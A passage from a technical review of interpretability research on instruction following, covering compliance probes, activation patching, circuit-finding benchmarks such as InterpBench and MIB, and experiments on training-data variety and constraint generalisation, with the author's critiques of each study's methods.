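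These vectors represent what the model should produce. The JSON vector favours tokens such as brackets and "json", and the German one favours "die" and "im". The Urdu vector also favours "Islam" and "Pakistan", so it contains associations as well as the constraint. None of this requires a general signal for compliance. The gains when the prompt already states the constraint suggest that a model may sometimes fail because it represents the constraint too weakly. If so, each constraint would have its own predictor of compliance, and no single direction would work for all of them.

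### Nine kinds of instruction

Rocchetti and Ferrara studied a wider range of instructions. Their nine kinds include writing a sentence with a set number of words, describing something in JSON, avoiding a word, and writing a positive or negative review. They trained specialist probes for each kind to distinguish compliant responses from non-compliant ones, and general probes on all nine kinds together. Half the responses of each kind complied, so recognising the kind of instruction gave a probe no advantage.

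| Model | General probes, accuracy (%) | Specialists, average accuracy (%) | Specialists, lowest to highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 68 | 75 | 66–84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 76 | 69–82 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 63 | 71 | 60–84 |

These figures average over every layer, probe type and token position, including positions before the response, where accuracy was about 50 per cent. The best probes therefore did considerably better. The general probes scored four to eight points lower, which is only modest evidence against a shared signal. Their success is also only weak evidence for one, because a single linear probe can add up nine unrelated signals.

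Testing each specialist probe on the other kinds of instruction is more informative. Most transferred poorly, but there were some exceptions. In Llama, for example, the topic probe was 78 to 87 per cent accurate on instructions about sentiment and instructions to avoid a word. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models coordinate many separate language skills, some of which serve several kinds of instruction.

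However, a specialist probe can succeed without detecting compliance. A probe for the JSON task, for example, may only need to tell valid JSON from invalid, which requires no information about the instruction. Such a probe would fail on sentiment whether or not the model also had a general compliance signal. In Qwen, the signals for JSON, character count and including a word were often stronger in ordinary text without an instruction than in responses to an instruction, which suggests that those probes were detecting general features of text.

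The researchers also removed the information used by one probe and measured the effect on another. They trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it used from the hidden states, and repeated this until a new probe was less than 55 per cent accurate. They then deleted the same directions from the states for a different kind of instruction and calculated

drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

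A fall from 90 to 80 per cent, for example, gives a drop of 0.25. Most drops were small, and some dependencies ran in only one direction. Deleting the information used by the general probe hardly affected most of the specialist probes. Rocchetti and Ferrara call this test causal, but they measured a probe's accuracy, not the model's behaviour. The test shows that the probes rely on largely different information, but the model may not use that information when it writes.

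### Why no signal could appear before the response

Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes were about 50 per cent accurate at the tokens between the prompt and the response. Accuracy rose sharply once the response began, stayed between 85 and 95 per cent, and peaked at the end-of-response token. They conclude that models monitor compliance as they write and do not plan it in advance.

Their appendix shows that the design could not have detected planning. The researchers collected a fixed set of responses from four language models and various text collections, then ran each prompt and response through the studied model in a single pass, rather than having it write its own answers. To create failures, they paired a correct response to one version of an instruction with a different version. For example, a correct 20-word sentence became a failed response to a request for five words.

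The same prompt therefore came before both successes and failures. As in Pola and Balasubramanian's control test, the hidden states were identical until the texts first differed, so a probe reading them could not tell the two outcomes apart. Its accuracy had to stay near 50 per cent even if the model plans its compliance in detail.

The later results show that a model's hidden states reflect whether a text it is reading fits the instruction, but not that the model monitors its own writing or uses this information to correct itself.

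Heo and colleagues could have detected a signal before the response because their models wrote the responses themselves. With the models choosing the most likely token at every step, the prompt determines whether the response will comply. The hidden states over the prompt must therefore contain this information in some form, though perhaps not one that a linear probe can read at the last token.

On mathematics problems, probes can read such a signal from a model's hidden states. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 50 answers per problem to estimate how often a model solved it. They then trained probes to predict this success rate from hidden states before the answer. For two Qwen2.5-Math models, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the actual rates, compared with 0.47 for a predictor based on the words in the problem. For GPT-OSS-20B,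 the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the model did more reasoning before answering. The state at the end of the prompt may be less predictive of the outcome when the model still has much of its reasoning to do.

The evidence is less encouraging for complying with constraints than for solving problems. Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* that internal states help somewhat in estimating whether a response complies but remain inadequate in more complex cases.

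### Able to do the task but not complying

A compliance signal would matter little if models failed only when they lacked the necessary ability. *Patches of Nonlinearity* separates compliance from ability by also counting how often an answer was of the right kind, even if it was wrong. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* describes a more direct test with Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The models first did a familiar task normally, and were then instructed to choose a wrong option, give the opposite sentiment, or return twice the correct number.

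The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model repeated the normal answer, counting only questions it had answered correctly under the normal instruction.

| Instruction and dataset | 0.8B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a wrong option (science questions) | 79.8 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Give the opposite sentiment (film reviews) | 93.6 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| Return twice the result (arithmetic problems) | 60.7 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

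The smallest model classified 82 per cent of the film reviews correctly, but nearly always gave the same answer when told to reverse it. Larger models generally followed the instructions more often, though the 27B model ignored the doubling instruction more often than the 9B model did. Wording could matter as much as size. On financial news, the 9B model repeated the original sentiment 57 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three wordings of the instruction.

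The 0.8B model solved only about 16 of the 180 arithmetic problems, so its arithmetic percentage is unreliable. With four options, a model that picked at random would repeat the right answer 25 per cent of the time, so the 9B model's 20.1 per cent is weak evidence that it complied. The new instructions are also harder, because the model has to find the normal answer and then change it without writing anything in between. A small model may be unable to combine these steps. Even so, a model that was merely confused would be unlikely to give the original sentiment more than 90 per cent of the time.

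In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) found a similar split with an instruction that adds almost no difficulty. They gave 20 instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and told them to reply with only the label of the correct option. Average accuracy was 63 per cent with numbers as labels, 42 per cent with letters and 33 per cent with Roman numerals. The questions and options were the same, so missing knowledge cannot explain the difference.

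Lim and Lim counted only exact matches, so a model got no credit if it gave the right letter but added the text of the option, which is a mild failure to comply. One Phi-3 model scored 64 per cent with number labels and 0.03 per cent with letters, which looks much more like a problem of format than of understanding. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model scored between 79 and 80 per cent with all three kinds of label. The researchers had compressed the models to 4-bit precision, which may also have affected the results.

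They then deleted the text of the options, leaving only the labels. Any choice was a guess, so a model that always picked a label should have scored about 25 per cent. With letters as labels, the average score was 13.9 per cent. If the guesses were unrelated to the answers, only about 56 per cent of replies (13.9/25) consisted of a valid label and nothing else.

Models can also comply for the wrong reason. Agarwal fine-tuned a Llama model to leave five common ingredients out of its recipes. The share of ingredient lists with none of the five rose from 4 per cent to about 90 per cent with supervised training and 92 per cent with reinforcement learning. But when Agarwal asked what a professional chef would use, the share of answers that included any of the five fell from 93 per cent to 36 per cent with supervised training and 14 per cent with reinforcement learning. The models had largely learned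 to avoid the words, even when asked about someone else's cooking. A probe that predicted this kind of compliance might be detecting a suppressed word rather than a rule the model was following.

### An experiment to settle the question

A test for a general signal needs the model's own responses and a comparison within each type of constraint. A researcher could choose several dozen constraints that the model can satisfy and a program can check. Sampling 50 responses to each prompt, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did in mathematics, would give each prompt a compliance rate. A probe trained on most of the constraints would then have to rank prompts by compliance rate for a constraint it had never seen, using only the model's state before the response. Recognising the constraint would not help, because all the prompts being ranked would share it. The probe would also have to beat predictors based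 on the prompt's length and wording.

To study monitoring, the researcher can instead compare successful and failed responses to the same prompt, since some prompts will produce both among their 50 responses. The model's states are identical before these responses begin, so the researcher can look for the point at which a probe trained on other constraints starts to distinguish successes from failures. To find out whether the model uses the signal the probe detects, the researcher could alter that signal partway through a response and see whether the rest complies more or less often.

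The strongest test would use opposing constraints, such as "include the word 'house'" and "avoid the word 'house'". Shifting the hidden state along a direction that merely makes "house" more likely would help the model follow the first but not the second, whereas a general compliance direction should help with both. A general direction should also make the model more likely to give the true sentiment when told to, and the opposite sentiment when told to give that instead.

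If no direction passed these tests, models could still have a shared mechanism for following instructions. The same attention heads might carry every constraint to the response, with different content each time, and a linear probe for compliance would miss this. A researcher could remove the heads that matter for half the constraints and measure compliance with the other half. If compliance with the other half also fell, while the model still answered requests without constraints well, the heads would be part of a general mechanism. If compliance fell only for the first half, separate mechanisms would be the better explanation.

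## How to tell whether an account of a mechanism is right

A synthetic task fixes the correct answers, but a trained network can reach them in more than one way. Suppose a theatre admits its own staff and anyone who has both a ticket and an ID. One procedure checks whether the visitor has both documents, then admits them if they do or if they are staff. Another checks whether the visitor has a ticket or is staff, and whether they have an ID or are staff, then admits them if both are true. The two procedures agree about every possible visitor, so a network's answers can't show which one it uses.

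Replacing an intermediate result can. Take a visitor who has an ID but no ticket, and a staff member who has neither. Both procedures turn the visitor away and admit the staff member. Now copy the first intermediate result from the staff member's case into the visitor's:

| Procedure | First result for the visitor | Result copied in | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ticket and ID) or staff | No | No | Turned away |
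| (ticket or staff) and (ID or staff) | No | Yes | Admitted |

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to 99.7 per cent accuracy on a task with this structure, using comparisons between tokens in place of tickets and IDs. When they swapped parts of hidden states between inputs, one part of a state in layer 7 behaved almost exactly like the "ticket and ID" result, so they concluded that the model uses the first procedure. This method is activation patching, but the researchers also compare the patched answer with the one their proposed procedure predicts.

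### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on the same data do sometimes learn different procedures. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had found a network that did this like a clock. It placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Zhong and colleagues found that some networks instead average the two points on the circle and work out which "pizza slice" the midpoint lies in. The two procedures give each candidate answer c a different score:

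clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum, but the pizza score shrinks when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles. One network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only one circle kept and 91.4 per cent with three.

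With a single circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in this network's scores and the clock formula explained 75 per cent. A researcher who had tested only the clock formula might have taken 75 per cent as reasonable support for it.

To find out what determines whether a network learns the clock or the pizza procedure, Zhong and colleagues mixed each network's learned attention with uniform attention. Networks with mostly uniform attention learned the pizza procedure, and those with mostly learned attention learned the clock procedure. The clock procedure requires multiplication, which attention makes possible, while the pizza procedure needs only absolute values, which other layers compute easily. Wider networks needed more learned attention before they switched to the clock procedure. Many networks used neither procedure, because both require arranging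 the numbers in circles, and only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of deeper ones did so.

Whether clocks and pizzas are different also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from several remainders. Each group of neurons favours candidate answers spaced at roughly even intervals, and together the groups single out one. Someone predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still needs to know whether it is a clock or a pizza.

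### Training a network to use a known procedure

If researchers choose a procedure in advance and train a network to use it, they can check whether a method for finding mechanisms recovers that procedure. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, built 86 small transformers this way, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the name-completion circuit from GPT-2 small. The models that Tracr itself compiles also have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, so a method could do well on them and fail on trained networks.

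They started from an existing method called interchange intervention training:

1. Assign each variable in the program to a part of the network, such as an attention head.
2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Run the program on the base, but give one variable the value it has for the source.
3. Run the network on the base too, replacing the output of the assigned part with its output for the source.
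4. Adjust the network's weights to bring its answer closer to the program's.

This leaves a loophole, because training never tests the parts that have no assigned variable. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network computes it as the sum of three parts: A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x. Only A is assigned a variable in the program. For x = 4 the network gives 14 + 4 − 4 = 14. Replacing A with its value for x = 1 gives 5 + 4 − 4 = 5, which matches the program. But replacing B with its value for x = 1 gives 14 + 1 − 4 = 11, although changing B should not affect the output.

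Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by also swapping the unassigned parts and penalising any change in the answer. They call this strict training, and its full loss has three terms:

ordinary error + mismatch with the program after a swap + λ × error after swapping an unassigned part

where λ sets the weight of the last term. They trained each of the 16 main models until it passed both kinds of swap on every validation example. Unassigned parts then had little effect on the answer, whereas they often mattered in models trained without the third term. Setting those parts to zero did change some answers, however. Researchers generally consider zeroing unreliable, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the built-in circuits may not be entirely true either.

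They then tried five circuit-finding methods on the 16 models, scoring how well each ranked the circuit's real connections above the others. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that affect the output, did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components. Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had not found a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, did poorly. EAP-IG, a version that averages gradients over several steps, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. The benchmark may exaggerate some of these differences, because strict training left the models with very small gradients, which could disadvantage plain EAP and subnetwork probing.

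### Ranking methods on pretrained models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of comparison to four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and keeps one small model with a known circuit. The four tasks are name completion, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions with the answer in the prompt, and school science questions. One track of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding a single variable inside a hidden state.

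Nobody knows the true circuits of the pretrained models, so the first track measures how much of a model's behaviour a proposed circuit C preserves:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap in score between two competing answers, N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A perfect circuit has f = 1. Mueller and colleagues measured f for circuits of many sizes and calculated its average distance from 1. The table gives results for name completion. For the known circuit, the score is the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it.

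| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, distance (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 0.5B, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

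Across all the tasks, EAP-IG averaged over inputs did best. Patching each connection in turn gave the lowest distance on GPT-2 small but ranked the known circuit's connections worse than random scores did. This method is slow, so Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it. Effects measured one at a time also may not predict joint effects, as with the interacting layers in the instruction-vector experiments. A single model with a known circuit is also weak evidence. No model in the table has both kinds of score, so we can't tell from the results whether a method that preserves behaviour well also finds the right connections.

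In the second track, researchers propose a variable and try to locate it. For example, a model that adds the way children are taught would carry a one when adding 17 + 25. If a patch replaces that carry with the zero from 30 + 47, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The best method overall was distributed alignment search, which uses the proposed procedure to guide its search for directions in the hidden state. In Gemma 2, it located the position of the correct multiple-choice answer well enough to predict 79 per cent of patched answers, averaged over layers. Individual neurons gave 56 per cent, and features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features, gave 48 per cent.

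The carry was much harder to find. The same search averaged 31 per cent in Gemma 2, which was no better than chance, and 52 per cent in Llama. A low score could mean the method missed the carry or the model adds in some other way. Only a test on a model whose procedure is known could separate the two explanations.

### From a request to a database query

All but one of InterpBench's models carry out short programs, and most of MIB's tasks use fixed templates. *TinySQL* (Quirke, Neo and colleagues, 2025) provides a graded set of tasks that falls between these two. The instruction is a request in words, the input is a description of a table, and the output is a query in SQL, a language for databases.

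| Level | Request | Correct query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Show me the salary from employees | SELECT salary FROM employees |
| 2 | List every salary in employees, largest first | SELECT salary FROM employees ORDER BY salary DESC |
| 3 | Count the employees by department | SELECT COUNT(id) FROM employees GROUP BY department |

Each level has one version that uses the table's exact names and another that uses synonyms, such as "earnings" for "salary". Level 1 also has a version with freer phrasing, so there are seven sets of 100,000 examples each. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned models with 33 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. On level 3 with synonyms, the smallest model wrote 86 per cent of queries exactly right, and the other two wrote about 99 per cent exactly right.

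Their interpretability methods agreed less well. Activation patching on the smallest model pointed to very different attention heads even for closely matched prompts that all requested a field from a three-field table. Sparse autoencoders gave steadier results, with heads 1, 8 and 10 in the first layer among the top four for field names in all eight analyses. But the researchers chose these heads by the size of their activations, which doesn't show that the model needs them. The models they analysed also all started from the same pretrained model, which may account for some of the consistency.

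EAP also identified heads, for the same four combinations of model and test data as the autoencoder analysis. The autoencoder analysis picked 32 heads in total across them, and the EAP circuits contained 19 of these. Random picks would have produced an overlap of about 17, because the EAP circuits kept between 6 and 12 of the 16 heads in each layer. The comparison is rough, since the EAP circuits cover the whole query and the autoencoder lists cover only field names, but it provides little evidence that the two methods found the same mechanism.

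In the larger models, the heads that EAP selected recovered only 5 to 10 per cent accuracy. Quirke and colleagues then kept every head in any layer where EAP had selected at least one. This raised accuracy to 82 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter model, but it meant keeping the heads in 14 of its 16 layers, so it did little to locate the mechanism.

The circuit a method finds may also depend on how the prompts are worded. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that EAP-IG finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define a behaviour.

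The analysis was more successful at exposing flaws in the data. In an early version, the models relied on line breaks in the SQL to find field names, so Quirke and colleagues removed the line breaks. They also put conflicting names in the request and the table description, and found that a model trained on exact names copied field names from the request and ignored the description. The synonyms in the request block that shortcut, because the model has to match them to the names in the description.

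### Equal accuracy from different mechanisms

Researchers can also use interventions to compare whole architectures. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) uses associative recall, where a model reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9" and must answer "3" when it sees "C" again. State space models keep a running summary of the text, whereas transformers attend back to earlier tokens. Transformers reached 100 per cent accuracy and Mamba, a state space model, 91 per cent, while two others, H3 and Hyena, did badly.

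To see how the successful models did it, the researchers corrupted the earlier "C", restored the original state at one position before the second layer, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back:

recovery = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_original − p_corrupted)

In transformers, restoring the state at "3" recovered nearly all of the lost performance, so the first layer must already have stored the key "C" with its value. In the best Mamba models, restoring the state at the final "C" had this effect, so the first layer had fetched the answer directly.

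The same difference appeared in a harder version where keys and values are not next to each other, although in one setting Mamba beat the transformer, with 92 per cent accuracy against 81 per cent. When Arora and colleagues held back a fifth of the possible question-and-answer pairs from training, each design used the same mechanism for the new pairs as for the familiar ones. Another design, BaseConv, stored keys with their values on familiar pairs but much less so on new ones, and it hardly generalised.

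They also checked the account of Mamba by changing the model's short convolution, a component that mixes each token with the few before it. When they shortened it to a single token, so that it could not connect a value to the preceding key, Mamba could no longer learn the task.

### Simplified descriptions and new data

A description of a mechanism must leave out details, and those details may matter only on new data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. The second layer finds the most recent bracket still open. The researchers simplified the vectors this layer uses for attention by reducing them to a few dimensions or replacing each with the centre of its cluster.

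The simplified model, with only four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was almost always right, but the simplified model often differed from it. The simplification seems to have kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer ones needed for new patterns. The clusters in Wu and Varshney's study are also a simplified description, so a close match on familiar instructions might not extend to new kinds of instructions.

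A simplified model can also perform better than the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to its top-scoring token, the simplified model matched the original on new patterns but slightly outperformed it on deeper nesting. Simplified versions of models trained on Java code also diverged from the originals. Simplifying one attention head that helps to repeat earlier words left 75 per cent of the predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61 per cent in other programming languages. There was no such gap for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket.

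Researchers can test an account on data they did not use to build it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares this to testing a child. If the child passes one test but fails a related one, we conclude that the first did not measure the ability we had in mind. MIB does this with a private test set, which for the name completion task contains names and objects absent from the public data.

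Li and colleagues also work out which inputs an account holds for. They connect two inputs if swapping states between them, in both directions, gives the predicted answers, and then look for large groups in which nearly every pair is connected. In about 78 per cent of swaps in their version of the theatre task, one state behaved as if it represented the final decision. These swaps worked mainly for visitors without both documents, because the state tracked only whether a visitor was staff, which is all that the decision depends on for that group.

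They also tested Gemma 2 on prompts listing ten people and what each did. According to one account, the model finds a person by their place in the list. This account held for the first three places and the last, but not for the middle. On new prompts selected by a rule based on this pattern, 90 per cent of swaps went as predicted. But these prompts were of the same kind as the old ones, whereas Friedman and colleagues found failures on new kinds of input. Addressing their warning would require testing swaps on longer lists or different sentences.

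The scores from interventions can mislead too. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method. On four tasks in pretrained models, the usual score favoured the circuit that did worse on unseen prompts in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. The average loss was at most 2 percentage points when signals from other prompts replaced those outside the circuit. When zeros replaced those signals, the score favoured the worse circuit in 38 to 44 per cent of pairs.

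Geng and colleagues blame the replacements, which give a circuit inputs it would not normally receive. To test this, they took 100 wrong choices, half from the pretrained models and half from InterpBench, and restored some of the original signals. The better circuit then ranked higher in 96 cases. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per case, so it would help to know how often the same changes overturn a correct ranking.

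A circuit can perform well on unseen prompts without being the mechanism the model uses. On nine of ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the full model more often, on average, than the built-in circuit of the same size.

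## How small-model findings fare on pretrained models and natural language

A researcher can explain a small network correctly and still learn little about the models people use. There are three main ways to check whether a finding carries over to those models.

| Check | What a failure would refute | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement on a pretrained model | That the pattern is common to language models | Whether it has the same cause there |
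| Repeat the change to the training data, using natural text | That the change has the same effect outside the synthetic task | Which difference between the datasets produced the effect |
| Train a small model to reproduce something seen in a large one | That the small setup has everything the behaviour needs | Whether the large model learned it in the same way |

### Task clusters in five open models

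Wu and Varshney looked for task clusters in five pretrained models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. They took 16 simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital, the plural of a noun or the French for an English word, and had ChatGPT reword each description 50 times. They combined the wordings with ten one-word inputs per task and report 8,800 examples in all. (These figures would give 8,000, so ChatGPT may have written more than 50 wordings for some tasks.)

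They then merged the 16 tasks into three categories (translation, linguistic and knowledge) and counted each category as one task. The table gives F1, with the adjusted Rand index in brackets.

| Model | Three categories | 16 original tasks | Task and input word together |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.959 (0.872) | 0.571 (0.438) | 0.940 (0.903) |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.953 (0.855) | 0.546 (0.381) | 0.936 (0.893) |
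| LLaMA-2-7B-Instruct | 0.917 (0.756) | 0.563 (0.339) | 0.932 (0.890) |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.887 (0.697) | 0.652 (0.485) | 0.465 (0.345) |
| Instruct-GPT-J-6B | 0.907 (0.749) | 0.471 (0.290) | 0.170 (0.084) |

The scores for the three categories are high with or without instruction tuning. But translating from French and translating into Italian are different functions, so the 16 original tasks are closer to the fifty synthetic ones than the categories are. The models separated the 16 tasks much less well than the categories. Wu and Varshney report only the layer with the best F1 for the categories, so another layer might have separated the 16 tasks better.

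The high LLaMA scores in the last column may mostly reflect the input word rather than the instruction. The hidden states come from the position of the input word, so the 50 or so differently worded prompts ending in "France" all have the same token there, and their states could group by that word alone. Layer 0 scores would show how much the input word explains by itself, but Wu and Varshney don't report them for the pretrained models.

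The type of input word could also help to separate the categories. The knowledge tasks take names of places and people, the linguistic tasks take English words, and three of the six translation tasks take foreign words. If a model sorted its states only by these three types of word, the three tasks that translate from English would be grouped with the linguistic ones, and the adjusted Rand index would be about 0.55 with tasks of equal size. Every model scored higher than that, so the type of word is probably not the whole explanation.

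Words in the instructions could still explain the result, since most requests for a translation contain "translate" or the name of a language. The synthetic dataset included hard examples to rule this out, but the natural one did not. A better test would use the same English nouns with "translate into French" and "give the plural", and keep the rest of the wording as similar as possible.

### Safety training and deleted abilities

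Jain and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and the chat versions of both on 500 safe and unsafe requests, similar in structure to their synthetic ones. As in their small model, the versions with safety training separated safe from unsafe requests more clearly, especially in the deeper layers.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety training, because the chat versions also had general instruction tuning. In the synthetic experiment, both models could already follow instructions, and only one had safety training. The measure also averages vectors from the end of the request and the start of the reply. Refusals often start with the same few words, which alone could bring the vectors for unsafe requests closer together. A cleaner test would train two copies of one pretrained model on the same conversations, leaving out the refusals for one copy, and measure the separation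 before the reply begins.

The earlier fine-tuning study by Jain and colleagues has a better control. They trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger language models, with instructions requesting features such as a twist or a bad ending. They then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, using three methods and two learning rates, and trained them to write twists again. Because they controlled the pretraining, they could compare these models with one that had never been trained on twists.

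Before the retraining, most of the fine-tuned models still put a twist in 31 to 69 per cent of their stories, so fine-tuning had hardly removed the behaviour. Only a method that added randomisation to filtered data reduced the share to the control model's level. The table gives the percentage for that method.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
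| Fine-tuned at the higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Fine-tuned at the lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The fine-tuned models relearned faster, which supports the view that they had kept much of the ability. However, nearly all the reported percentages are close to multiples of 1/16, so each may come from only about 16 stories. If so, the gap between 44 and 31 per cent after 30 steps is two stories. The probes provide useful additional evidence that, at the lower learning rate, none of the three methods removed much of the information about twists from the hidden states.

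### Variety in natural training data

Zhang and colleagues repeated their diversity experiment with natural instructions by fine-tuning DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, on 20,000 examples. They started with only programming examples, then replaced some with general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The average score covers HumanEval and MBPP, which are sets of short programming problems, and a version of each with stricter tests.

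| General instructions | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) | Average of four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 75.7 | 64.2 |
| 1,000 | 67.1 | 75.7 | 66.2 |
| 2,000 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| 3,000 | 64.6 | 76.4 | 66.2 |
| 4,000 | 65.2 | 76.7 | 66.0 |
| 5,000 | 64.6 | 73.9 | 64.5 |

The best mixture slightly outperformed 75,000 programming examples, which gave an average of 66.4. Another model, CodeQwen, also improved with 2,000 general instructions, from 65.4 to 68.1, and fell back to 66.0 with 4,000. Zhang and colleagues found the same rise and fall with algebra rules. The evidence for the exact peak is weak, though, because nearly all of DeepSeek-Coder's gain came from HumanEval, where its rise from 62.2 to 68.3 per cent means it solved ten more of the 164 problems.

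Their experiment with a general-purpose model gives a clearer result. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, either alone or mixed with broader instructions. The table gives the fine-tuned models' scores on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable constraints, and on other tests.

| Training data | IFEval | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 reasoning problems | 25.3 | 47.3 |
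| 80,000 reasoning problems | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| 10,000 reasoning problems and 10,000 from OpenOrca | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 10,000 reasoning problems and 10,000 from Alpaca | 36.4 | 51.5 |

Training on four times as many reasoning problems did not improve the model's ability to follow constraints, but training on a broader mixture the same size as the original set improved it a great deal. This resembles the synthetic result that more rules of one kind do not help with other kinds. Broader data did not always help with the other tests, however. In a set of 60,000 examples, replacing 20,000 reasoning problems with Alpaca data lowered the average on those tests from 50.4 to 47.9.

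These experiments also can't test the threshold of several hundred rules found in the synthetic tasks, because nobody can count the distinct instructions in Alpaca the way one can count rewriting rules. The datasets also differ in quality, format and topic as well as variety. OpenOrca and Alpaca both broadened the training data, but their effects on IFEval differed by more than seven points.

### Constraints that training did not cover

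A model can do well on IFEval by training on its 25 types of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with IFBench, a benchmark that adds 58 new types of constraint to 300 previously unpublished user requests. In 2025, many leading models scored above 80 per cent on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 per cent on IFBench.

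Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that models overfit to the old constraints. The difference in scores is not enough to show this, because they also chose the new constraints to be challenging. For example, one requires two statements for every question, which is harder than including a keyword. Separating the effect of novelty from that of difficulty would require new constraints that are no harder than the old ones.

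Their training experiments give better evidence of narrow learning. They trained models by reinforcement learning, with a program checking whether each answer met its constraints. In one experiment, the training and test constraints had the same form but different numbers, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. The model did consistently worse than when the ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

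Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote 29 new training constraints, none of them in IFBench, to exercise skills that models lacked, such as copying and counting. Training on these and the 25 from IFEval raised the IFBench score of an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, from 25.5 to 44.6 per cent. Its score on constraints about words rose from 7.0 to 48.1, but on counting only from 45.3 to 53.1. Varying the number of IFEval constraints in the training data made less difference to the IFBench score, so the model may have benefited more from practising those skills than from seeing a greater variety of constraints.

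Combining constraints helped too. The best results came from training prompts with up to five or six constraints, even though IFBench prompts contain at most two. *VerIF* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on only five types of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style) improved performance on most types in IFEval, including some that training had not covered, though the improvement was larger for the types it had covered.

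### When another kind of task does harm

Adding a task can also make a model worse at others. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, generated eight types of question from 110 neuroscience papers, including definitions, multiple-choice questions, questions that require several steps, and requests to criticise a study's methods. They trained Qwen3 and Mistral models on different mixtures, always with 6,000 examples in total, and tested them on a type absent from the mixture. Their formula for the accuracy on that type is

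accuracy ≈ μ + Σ βₛzₛ

where zₛ is 1 if the mixture contains source s and 0 otherwise, βₛ is the effect of including that source, and μ is a constant.

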